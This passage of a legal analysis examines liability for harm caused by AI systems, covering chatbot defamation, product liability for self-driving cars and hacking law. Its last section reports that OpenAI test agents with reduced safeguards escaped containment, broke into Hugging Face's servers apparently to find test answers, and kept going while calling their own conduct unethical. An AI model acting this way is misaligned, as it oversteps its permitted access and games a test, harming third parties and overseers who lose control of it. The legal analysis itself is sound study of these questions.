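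The Hamm judges gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the case as not final as of June. Even a ruling there might not settle the legal question in the Munich publisher's case. The Hamm judges said that the rules on indirect interference do not apply to unfair competition, so the Federal Court of Justice could uphold their decision without addressing those rules.

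### Whose fault is it when nobody wrote the sentence?

The German courts mostly avoided this question because the claimants wanted injunctions, which a German court can grant without finding anyone at fault. American defamation plaintiffs usually want money, and they normally have to prove fault to get it.

*Walters v. OpenAI*, decided by a Georgia state court in May 2025, shows how difficult it can be to say who is speaking when an AI makes a false statement. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit brought by a gun rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT invented a complaint that accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had nothing to do with the case. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI, and the judge ruled for the company without a trial.

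One reason was the judge's conclusion that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link to the lawsuit, and OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT's output could be wrong.

Part of the apparent conflict with the Munich ruling comes from the facts. Riehl had specific reasons to doubt that particular answer, while the Munich judges found no warning in the overviews. But the courts do disagree about general warnings. The clinic in Hamm had also argued that people know chatbots make mistakes. The judges there answered that many consumers trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer errors than people do. They cited no evidence for this, but sensibly pointed out that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected patients to disbelieve it.

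Walters also failed to prove fault. A private person usually has to show at least negligence, and the judge found no evidence that OpenAI had taken less care than a reasonable company would have. Walters argued that it was careless to release a system known to make things up. The judge rejected this argument because that reasoning would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful the company had been.

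The judge also held that Walters was a public figure. American public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which created this rule, the Supreme Court looked for that state of mind in the people at the newspaper who were responsible for publishing the text. OpenAI had no such person, because no one had seen the sentence before Riehl did.

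Imagining a person in the AI's place shows how much it helps the company that the software's "knowledge" doesn't count. If a human researcher had invented the embezzlement charge, the researcher would have known it was invented, and malice would have been easy to prove. Invention is normally the clearest case of fault, but when an AI invents something, there may be no fault at all, because the company did not know about it.

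Once the victim has told the company about a particular falsehood, people at the company know about it and can be at fault if they let it continue. The Munich publisher complained twice and got much the same text eight days later, whereas Walters sued OpenAI without first asking it for a correction.

Finally, Walters admitted to suffering no actual damage, and the only person who read the accusation hadn't believed it. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI companies are safe from defamation claims. A plaintiff whose customers had believed a false statement would have a much stronger claim.

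### Does Section 230 cover generated text?

An American company might hope to avoid liability for its AI's false statements through Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why someone defamed in a Facebook post can usually sue the user who wrote it but not Facebook. The protection does not apply if the service is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information.

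The argument for applying Section 230 to AI is that a language model only recombines what other people wrote and responds to what a user typed. This argument is strongest when an overview quotes a web page word for word. It is weak for the claims in the Munich case, because Section 230 covers only information provided by someone else, and none of the linked pages contained those claims. The answer is much less clear when an overview faithfully paraphrases a false source, because search engines have shortened other people's pages into snippets for years.

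The Supreme Court has not decided whether Section 230 covers generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 hearing that AI-generated content goes beyond selecting or digesting what others have written and would not be protected. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have also said that it should not cover generative AI. These statements do not bind courts, but the text of the statute seems to support them. It would also be strange to protect Google because software wrote the false overview, since Section 230 would not have helped Google if its employees had written it.

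Losing the protection of Section 230 would not make a company liable. A plaintiff would still have to prove everything that Walters couldn't.

### Two plaintiffs who lost business

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says it can prove the harm that Walters could not. According to its complaint, Google's AI Overviews told people that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River. The company says customers canceled contracts as a result, and it wants at least $110 million. It sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. The two sides argued over whether a state or federal court should hear the case, and by the end of that year no court had ruled on whether Google was liable. If the courts treat Wolf River as a private figure rather than a public one, it may need to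 prove only negligence.

In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia canceled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after a Google AI Overview wrongly described MacIsaac as a sex offender, apparently because of confusion with someone of the same surname. MacIsaac has since sued Google.

MacIsaac would have an easier case under Canadian law than Walters had under Georgia law. A Canadian claimant does not have to prove that the speaker was careless, and the courts presume that a defamatory statement caused some damage. Google could defend itself by showing that it had communicated responsibly on a matter of public interest, but it would have to explain what it did to check the claim. It would probably also argue that it was not the publisher. In *Crookes v. Newton* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada held that someone who merely links to a defamatory page does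 not publish what is on it. That ruling would protect Google's list of links, but it is much harder to apply to a paragraph that Google's own software wrote above them.

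## Is harm done by an AI judged as carelessness or as a product defect?

It depends mostly on whom the victim sues. If a delivery driver hits a cyclist, the cyclist has to show that the driver was careless. If software was driving, the cyclist will probably sue the company that made it and argue that the software was defective. A product can be defective even if everyone who worked on it was careful. The cyclist might also sue the delivery company for carelessness in choosing or supervising the software.

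American product liability, often called "strict", is only partly strict for software. A maker is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a crack in one brake disc, because that disc differs from the intended design. Copies of a program are normally identical, so someone injured by an AI usually has to challenge its design or its warnings. Courts in many states ask whether the maker could have reduced the risk with a reasonable alternative design, which involves weighing the cost of a change against the harm it would prevent, much as in a negligence case. Courts in some states ask instead, or as well, whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

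American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate, Arnold (2023) complained that they had avoided the question for over a decade and asked Congress to declare AI systems products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's companion chatbot, the judge let product liability claims proceed over defects in the app but not over the ideas it expressed. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy but leaves open whether the harm is judged as carelessness or as a product defect.

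### Abbott's reasonable computer

Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, thinks the law should judge some machines by the test it uses for people. *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) compares three crane accidents. In the first, a human operator mistakes the drop-off point and drops a steel frame on a passerby. The operator is liable for carelessness, and the employer may be liable too. In the second, a crane tips over during normal use, and its manufacturer is liable for the defect. In the third, a computer running an unmanned crane drops a frame in the wrong place.

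Current law treats an unmanned crane that drops a frame like a crane that tips over, as a defective product. Abbott would treat it like a human operator who drops the frame, because the mistake and the result are the same. A court would then ask whether a reasonable operator would have dropped the frame there. This is role substitution, but it changes the legal standard from product defect to carelessness as well as changing what the AI is compared with.

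The proposal applies only if the computer is doing a task that a person could reasonably do and decides for itself how to do it. The supplier must also prove that the computer is safer on average than a person. If the supplier can't prove this, ordinary product liability still applies. If it can, the court looks at what the computer did in the accident and ignores how well the supplier designed it. The supplier still pays any damages.

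Abbott argues that a stricter rule for machines discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines. Suppose a human driver causes one death per 100 million miles and a computer causes one per billion. If each drives ten billion miles, 110 people die. Making the computer ten times safer reduces the total to 101, but replacing the human with a second, unimproved computer reduces it to 20. Abbott concludes that once machines are safer than people, the law should focus more on getting them into use than on perfecting them.

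Abbott would eventually reverse the comparison and judge people by what a machine would have done. For example, a child might run into the road 150 feet ahead of a car traveling at 40 miles per hour. If a self-driving car would have stopped in about 100 feet, a human driver who hit the child would be liable, even if no human could have stopped in time. The rule would apply only where the driver could practicably have used a self-driving car. It would make people almost strictly liable for accidents that machines avoid. Abbott accepts this because negligence law already holds people with slow reflexes to a standard they can't always meet.

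### Counting the crashes

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of test matters. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers cause 100 injury crashes and an AI fleet causes 18. An attentive human would have avoided 5 of the 18. An affordable change to the software would have prevented 9, including 4 of those 5.

| Standard | What a court asks | Crashes that bring liability |
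|---|---|---|
| Per-crash human standard | Would an attentive human have avoided this crash? | 5 |
| Fleet average | Does the fleet crash more often than human drivers? | 0 |
| Defect test | Would an affordable design change have prevented this crash? | 9 |
| Strict liability | Did the AI cause this crash? | 18 |

Abbott uses the fleet average to decide whether a supplier qualifies for the human standard, and then applies the human standard to each crash. That seems much better than letting the average decide everything, since we don't excuse drivers for running a red light just because they had no accidents in the previous ten years.

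But the human standard and the defect test also give different results in some crashes. In five of the 18, an affordable change would have prevented an injury that no attentive human could have avoided. Perhaps the car's sensors could see around a parked truck, but the software ignored the data. The victims would win under the defect test but lose under Abbott's. A company could therefore leave in place a flaw that was cheap to fix and owe nothing, as long as the flaw only mattered where humans would have crashed too. Abbott's later standard, which compares computers with one another, would solve this problem, but it might not apply for decades in some industries.

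An attentive human would avoid some crashes that no affordable change to the software would have prevented. The victim of such a crash would receive compensation under Abbott's test but not under the defect test.

The example also gives reason to doubt that strict liability would discourage safer machines. Suppose the human drivers were careless in 80 of their 100 crashes, and each crash costs $100,000. They and their insurers pay $8 million. Under strict liability, the AI company pays for all 18 of its crashes, or $1.8 million. It will probably add this to its prices, but its customers will save more on insurance than they pay in higher prices.

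Abbott's worry is more realistic for a machine that is only slightly safer than people. If the fleet caused 90 crashes, strict liability would cost $9 million, compared with $8 million for the humans, even though there were ten fewer crashes. It would also be hardest to prove that a machine is safer when the difference is this small.

### What Waymo's record can prove

The 18 in the example comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 841 fewer crashes over the full distance.

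The 5 in the example is a guess, because we can't tell from these figures how many of the remaining crashes an attentive human would have avoided. Waymo counts a crash regardless of who was at fault, and 88 of its roughly 180 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, in which the car behind is often to blame.

The human benchmark is also partly an estimate. Many crashes by human drivers are never reported to police, so Waymo raised the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without this adjustment the reduction would be about 74%, which is still large. The comparison excludes freeways.

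*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, supports the general conclusion. IIHS found 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's 82% is based on a different measure, so the two figures don't contradict each other. IIHS also found that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement. That matters for Abbott's proposal because a court would need reliable data to decide which test to apply.

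Waymo could probably meet Abbott's condition, but a smaller company might not be able to, even with a safe car. Abbott put the human death rate at about one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause only two or three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. A company with five million miles could prove almost nothing about deaths and little about serious injuries. Software also changes, and it isn't obvious how much evidence from last year's version should count for this year's. Abbott would let plaintiffs challenge a maker's predictions with later crash data, but early victims would have little of it.

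### Two tests for one Tesla crash

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how both tests can apply to the same accident. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped a phone and reached for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

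Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Beth Bloom dismissed claims that Tesla had manufactured the car defectively or carelessly misrepresented it. But she let a jury decide whether the design was defective. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, one alleged defect was that drivers could turn Autopilot on where it was not designed to work, such as the two-lane surface street where the crash happened. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* adds that the plaintiffs also criticized how Tesla made sure drivers were paying attention.

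According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury found in August 2025 that McGee's negligence and a defect in the car had both legally caused the harm. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla had to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

Abbott's proposal does not handle the alleged defects well. An attentive human would presumably have braked for a parked vehicle, so the human standard could also have made Tesla liable if Autopilot had qualified as a substitute for a driver. But Tesla decides which roads Autopilot will work on and how closely the car monitors the person at the wheel. No driver makes those design choices, so a test based only on how the computer drove would miss them. Abbott would have the human and the computer share liability when both are at fault, but that would divide the damages without addressing Tesla's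 design choices.

Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. It and other business groups filed a brief opposing any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features".

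Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes, according to Electrek. The limit would reduce them to roughly $129 million. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing bad enough to deserve punishment. The court could accept this argument and still leave the finding of a defect in place.

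### Europe makes software a product

The European Union has moved away from Abbott's position. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs in a car or on a distant server. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

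A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, whether the product can keep learning after release. The victim does not have to show that the maker was careless. The maker can also be liable for a defect that a later update introduces, or for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe.

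The directive makes defects easier to prove, which matters for software that outsiders can't inspect. A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, was likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

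Liability is still not completely strict, because a company can usually avoid it by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although EU countries can remove this defense. So a European court would not necessarily award damages for all 18 crashes in the example.

The directive also covers only some kinds of harm. It compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, some property damage and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't have helped Air Canada's customer recover a fare. It also wouldn't have helped the Munich publisher repair its reputation.

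The European Commission proposed a companion law for negligence claims, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. A victim would still have had to prove that a defendant was at fault, but a court could then have presumed that the fault caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so later that year.

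This makes the difference between the two tests more important in Europe. The law makes it easier for someone injured by a hospital's AI to prove a claim against the software's maker. If the software was sound but the hospital used it carelessly, the victim must rely on ordinary national negligence law. Victims' lawyers will therefore have a reason to describe careless use as a defect where they can.

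### Britain compares the AI to a careful driver

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 compares software with human drivers to decide which cars may drive themselves. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

This is a harder test than beating the average human driver, because the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Suppose the 100 human crashes in the example would fall to 30 if everyone drove carefully and competently. A fleet with 40 crashes would be much safer than real drivers but would still fail the British test. Keeping it off the roads could lead to more injuries if people drove themselves instead. The Act partly accounts for this by requiring that the principles also aim to make the roads safer overall.

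Once the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. They still have to insure the car, stay fit to drive and take over if the car gives them a proper warning. The company behind the self-driving system answers to the regulator, which can fine it or withdraw its authorization.

Injured people instead claim under a 2018 law, which makes the car's insurer pay for an accident that the car caused while driving itself. The victim doesn't have to prove carelessness or a defect, so the victims of all 18 crashes could receive compensation. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, and nobody needs to argue about defects until it does. This seems sensible, because an insurer can afford experts and an injured pedestrian usually can't. The government has aimed to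 have the full 2024 scheme working in the second half of 2027.

### Traffic tickets without a driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket, because there was no driver to give it to. Since July 2026, California police have been able to give the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead. The manufacturer must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants the permits for driverless cars.

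A person who makes an illegal U-turn usually gets a fine and a point on their license, while the notice for a driverless car carries neither. But the department can restrict or suspend the company's permit, which would affect its whole fleet. This makes some sense, since every car running the same software may make the same mistake, whereas one driver's U-turn isn't evidence about other drivers. However, a single notice has almost no consequences for the company, so the approach works only if the department acts when notices accumulate.

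### Is advanced AI abnormally dangerous?

Some people think liability for harm done by the most capable AI systems should not depend on carelessness or a defect. American courts already apply this kind of liability, called strict liability, to a few "abnormally dangerous" or "ultrahazardous" activities, such as blasting rock with dynamite.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), Keith Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, would add advanced AI to the list. He argues that victims should not have to bear a risk that care cannot remove, and that developers themselves describe their models as increasingly good at breaking into computers and admit that safeguards will be imperfect. He adds that strict liability would spare juries from deciding what reasonable care means in a field where research changes every few months. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes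 Rogue*, likewise questions whether negligence is adequate if careful use of AI agents still leaves a risk to outsiders.

There is a good economic argument for strict liability. Suppose a test of a new model is worth $1 million to its developer, but would on average cause $3 million of harm to other people even with every reasonable precaution. In a negligence case, courts mostly look at the precautions. If they were adequate, the developer owes nothing, so it runs the test. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $3 million, so it doesn't run the test.

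But others may benefit from the test too. If it also revealed security flaws, and fixing them was worth $5 million to everyone else, the test would be worth running, but strict liability might deter the developer from running it. The argument is therefore strongest for activities whose benefits go mainly to the company.

The legal definition of an abnormally dangerous activity is another obstacle. Courts usually ask whether the activity creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful, and whether it is in common use. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage rather than financial loss and stolen data. Many people now use advanced models for ordinary work, which also makes the activity less like blasting. Driving kills tens of thousands of Americans a year, but courts judge it under negligence, partly because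 it is common. It would be odd to call Waymo's cars abnormally dangerous if they injure fewer people than the drivers they replace.

The category "advanced AI" therefore seems too broad. Porcaro's rule might make both the company hosting a model and its user liable for the full harm, so a small business could owe damages for an agent it had used carefully. Arnold proposed a narrower list that included harms from biological and chemical weapons and from models that copy themselves out of a company's control. *Untangling AI Liability*, by Ken Abraham and Cathy Sharkey, also rejects a single rule. According to the abstract Robinette posted, it would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on the setting. Their approach fits the evidence better, though courts would have to decide which setting each case belonged to.

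### Do people blame machines more?

Even if the legal rule is right, jurors have to apply it, and they may react differently to a machine than to a person. Experiments suggest that they often do, but not always in the same direction.

In *Machines versus humans*, Peng Liu and colleagues (2019) ran five experiments with 1,267 participants in total, who read about a crash involving either a self-driving car or a human-driven one. Participants rated the crash as more severe when the car was self-driving, whether the crash injured or killed someone, and whether or not that car had caused it. Perceived severity isn't the same as blame, but it could easily influence an award of damages.

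Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015) measured blame in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, two online experiments with 316 participants. In the scenario, a runaway train was about to kill four miners, and either a repairman or a repair robot could divert it onto a track where it would kill one. People blamed the robot more than the repairman for letting the four die. They blamed the repairman more for diverting the train than for doing nothing. People seem to expect different decisions from a machine than from a person. This is a problem for a legal test that assumes one standard for both.

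People may blame a driver who shares control with software more than they blame the software. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) described cars that killed a pedestrian while under the shared control of two drivers, each of which could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The Tesla jury fit this pattern when it assigned two-thirds of the fault to McGee, but the $200 million in punitive damages hardly suggests leniency toward the company.

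In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues compared reactions to humans and machines across dozens of scenarios and found that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. This is close to the legal difference between negligence and strict liability. It is also a problem for Abbott's proposal, which would ask jurors to disregard that a machine was driving and decide whether a reasonable person would have done the same. If jurors can't do that, they may hold AI companies to a stricter standard than negligence, whatever the judge tells them.

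## What happens when the wrong requires intention or agreement?

For some wrongs, liability depends partly on what somebody was thinking, though jurors may be inclined to judge a machine by what it did. American hacking law mostly punishes people who meant to get into a computer, and price-fixing law punishes competitors who agreed with each other. If software breaks into a computer or pushes up prices without anyone intending or agreeing to it, there may be nobody to convict, even if the conduct looks just like a crime.

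### Who hacked Hugging Face?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards and meant to keep them inside a closed environment. Agents running on the models got out, and in July they broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently because they had worked out that the test answers might be there. The public broadcaster KQED points out that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company. According to Senate testimony that Liu reports, about 700 of the roughly 10,000 agents OpenAI launched took part in the break-in.

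Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it. According to the California Attorney General's November *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI, the company claims it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. It is a separate crime under the act to recklessly cause damage through such access. If OpenAI employees had done what the agents did, prosecutors could probably have proved both offenses.

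Access is the easiest element to attribute to OpenAI. A hacker who uses a program to get into a computer has still accessed it, and OpenAI was running these agents. Federal law also has its own form of role substitution for people who act through others. Anyone who willfully causes an act commits a crime if performing it directly would have been a crime. But because the person must act willfully, it still matters what somebody at OpenAI had in mind.

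The agents also clearly lacked authorization, since Hugging Face never gave them any. But under the Justice Department's charging policy, which Johnson quotes, prosecutors must also be ready to show that the defendant knew at the time why the access was unauthorized. Some of the agents seem to have recorded such knowledge themselves. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) recounts a complaint that cites METR's investigation, in which some agents' written reasoning called their conduct "out of scope and unethical". Those words would be close to a confession if an employee had written them, but coming from an agent, they show what OpenAI knew only if a person at the company read them in time.

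The case against OpenAI probably fails on intention. An American company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Courts have sometimes added together what several employees knew, so that a company can't escape liability by dividing the facts among departments. But an AI agent isn't an employee, and adding up what everyone at OpenAI knew doesn't produce an intention to enter Hugging Face's servers if none of them had it. The law can also carry a criminal intention over from one victim to another, so someone who tries to kill one person and kills another instead is guilty of murder. But OpenAI intended its agents to hack its own test targets, which is legal, so there is no criminal intention to carry over.

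Some lawyers see a way around this in the provision on reckless damage. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that switching off a capable model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to outside networks could count as recklessness. They may well be right, but in this provision recklessness applies only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. OpenAI's alleged carelessness was about whether its agents would break into anyone's systems at all.

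Cohen and colleagues also rely on *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He wanted to show that computer security was poor and did not intend to crash anything. But the program copied itself far more often than he had expected, and machines failed at universities and military sites across the country. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended to cause damage. The appeals court upheld his conviction because the law at that time required only that the access be intentional.

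*Morris* shows that a person can be guilty of what their program does after they lose control of it. But Morris had written the program to enter other people's computers, and lost control only of what happened next. In the other case that Cohen and colleagues cite, Porsche's software update allegedly damaged a customer's car by accident, but there too, the company had sent the update on purpose.

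### Does it count as knowledge after the second time?

On June 2, 2026, a month before the break-in, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. The order can make prosecutors keener to bring such cases, but as Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) points out, it does not expand the scope of the CFAA. Cohen and colleagues therefore seem to overstate its effect when they say that companies may now face criminal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier.

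Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, was more willing to consider one, arguing that only the first company whose agents did this could say it didn't know they were capable of it. After a second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju argued, the next one is at least "knowing".

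Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed or confirmed hacks by their models, and California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But knowing that such incidents could happen is different from knowing that one is happening, and usually amounts to recklessness.

The difference shrinks when a company runs agents in large numbers. If one agent in a thousand breaks out of a test, a company that runs 10,000 can be almost certain that at least one will. Kajunju would presumably call that knowledge, and it is hard to disagree. But a construction company that builds enough skyscrapers can be just as certain that a worker will eventually die, and we don't say that it killed the worker intentionally. The CFAA requires intention. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986 to exclude people who got into a computer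 by mistake or through carelessness. So even if Kajunju is right that the company knows, knowledge may not be enough for a federal conviction.

Prosecutors could also argue willful blindness, which courts accept as a substitute for knowledge. Under a 2011 Supreme Court decision, the defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Monitoring a test badly meets that standard only if someone did so to avoid finding out. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, but only ignoring the signs could count as willful blindness.

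The strongest evidence of knowledge comes from the week before the break-in. According to the complaint that Bot Mutiny describes, OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on July 5 and resumed its tests on July 7. Senator Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after detecting the behavior, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. His criticism seems fair if the people who restarted the tests understood what had happened. But they could have known that agents were misusing OpenAI's own systems without knowing that the agents would attack somebody else's.

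Prosecutors had filed no charges by October 13, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*.

### Suing without an intention

California's computer crime law looks easier to satisfy. It applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses "or causes to be accessed" a computer. It therefore doesn't require intention, and it plainly covers people who act through software. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI under this law in San Francisco on September 29, 2026. Hugging Face could have brought a much simpler case but has chosen not to sue.

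LASST also relies on AB 316, the California law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. OpenAI can still argue that it didn't know, because LASST has to prove knowledge. LASST therefore also needs its allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, which Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarizes.

LASST must also show that it suffered an injury of its own, because it brought the claim through California's Unfair Competition Law. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna. LASST wants no damages, only an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, including through its agents.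 Because the proposed order repeats the word "knowingly", OpenAI could use the same defense after another incident. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and the case is pending.

Notice can establish knowledge, much as a victim's complaint does in defamation. Perplexity, an AI company, had a browser that shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts, with their permission. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction, finding that Amazon would probably succeed on some of its hacking claims. According to Alston & Bird, the judge's analysis relied largely on the fact that the access continued after Amazon refused it. The court did not need to decide whether the browser knew anything, because people at Perplexity knew what it was doing and that Amazon objected. By the end of July 2026, the injunction was on hold during Perplexity's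 appeal.

Government lawyers have mostly chosen claims that don't require proof of a guilty mind. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community depends on. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", wording typical of a negligence claim, and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. It wants a court order and penalties of $2,500 for each violation it proves, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). Even if a court counted each of the 700 agents as a violation, the penalties would total only $1.75 million, so the order matters more. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.

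The FTC's inquiry also avoids the problem of proving intent, because a business practice can be legally unfair to consumers even if nobody meant to hurt them. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called the inquiry the first major US regulatory action after the reports of rogue agents. The FTC is still investigating and has not accused anyone of breaking the law. Alabama is investigating OpenAI under its own consumer protection law.

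The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026, according to a December 4 Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model for breaking the rules "intentionally or negligently", so carelessness is enough. It is harder to say whether the rules apply, since some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers tests like OpenAI's, The Next Web reported in October.

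### Judging the AI by what it did

Ayres and Balkin point out that rules about intention could leave AI beyond the law's reach. As a general solution, they propose judging AI agents by objective standards, which compare an agent's behavior with reasonable behavior without considering its state of mind. A court could presume that the agent intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, require reasonable care regardless of intention, or impose strict liability. In each case, the people and organizations behind the agent would be responsible for it. Ayres and Balkin also argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

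The presumption of intention works badly for the Hugging Face incident. A court could easily presume that the agents intended to get into the servers, since that was the obvious result of what they did. But if the court attributes this intention to OpenAI, it convicts the company of an intentional crime that no human intended. If it doesn't, the presumption has no effect, because the agents can't be defendants.

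The standard of reasonable care works much better. A court would ask whether a careful developer would have run this test with these safeguards and this little monitoring, and whether it would have restarted it on July 7. The court could answer from OpenAI's records without deciding what anyone believed. It would also matter less whether AI agents lack intentions in the human sense, as Ayres and Balkin argued in 2024. That claim is harder to accept when an agent calls its own conduct unethical and carries on, but a careful developer would have tried to contain the agent whether or not it had intentions.

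Their proposal is therefore convincing for compensation but much less so for punishment. The Supreme Court has repeatedly said that wrongdoing must generally be conscious to be criminal, and in 2015 it threw out a conviction for threats because the jury had considered only how a reasonable person would understand the defendant's words. This requirement makes sense because a thief who tells an agent to break into a bank and a laboratory that fails to contain its agents may cause identical damage, but the thief deserves prison and the laboratory may not. Alston & Bird thinks existing law can handle the thief, because the agent is a tool and the intention belongs to the person who gave the order. Objective standards should supplement that rule rather than replace it.

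Several proposals in Congress would change the mental state the law requires. Hawley's would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, Roll Call reports. His proposal could cover the Hugging Face break-in without proof of intention if a court found that OpenAI had consciously risked an escape. Bailey doubted that amending the CFAA for AI would help, since hacking laws are supposed to apply regardless of the technology used.

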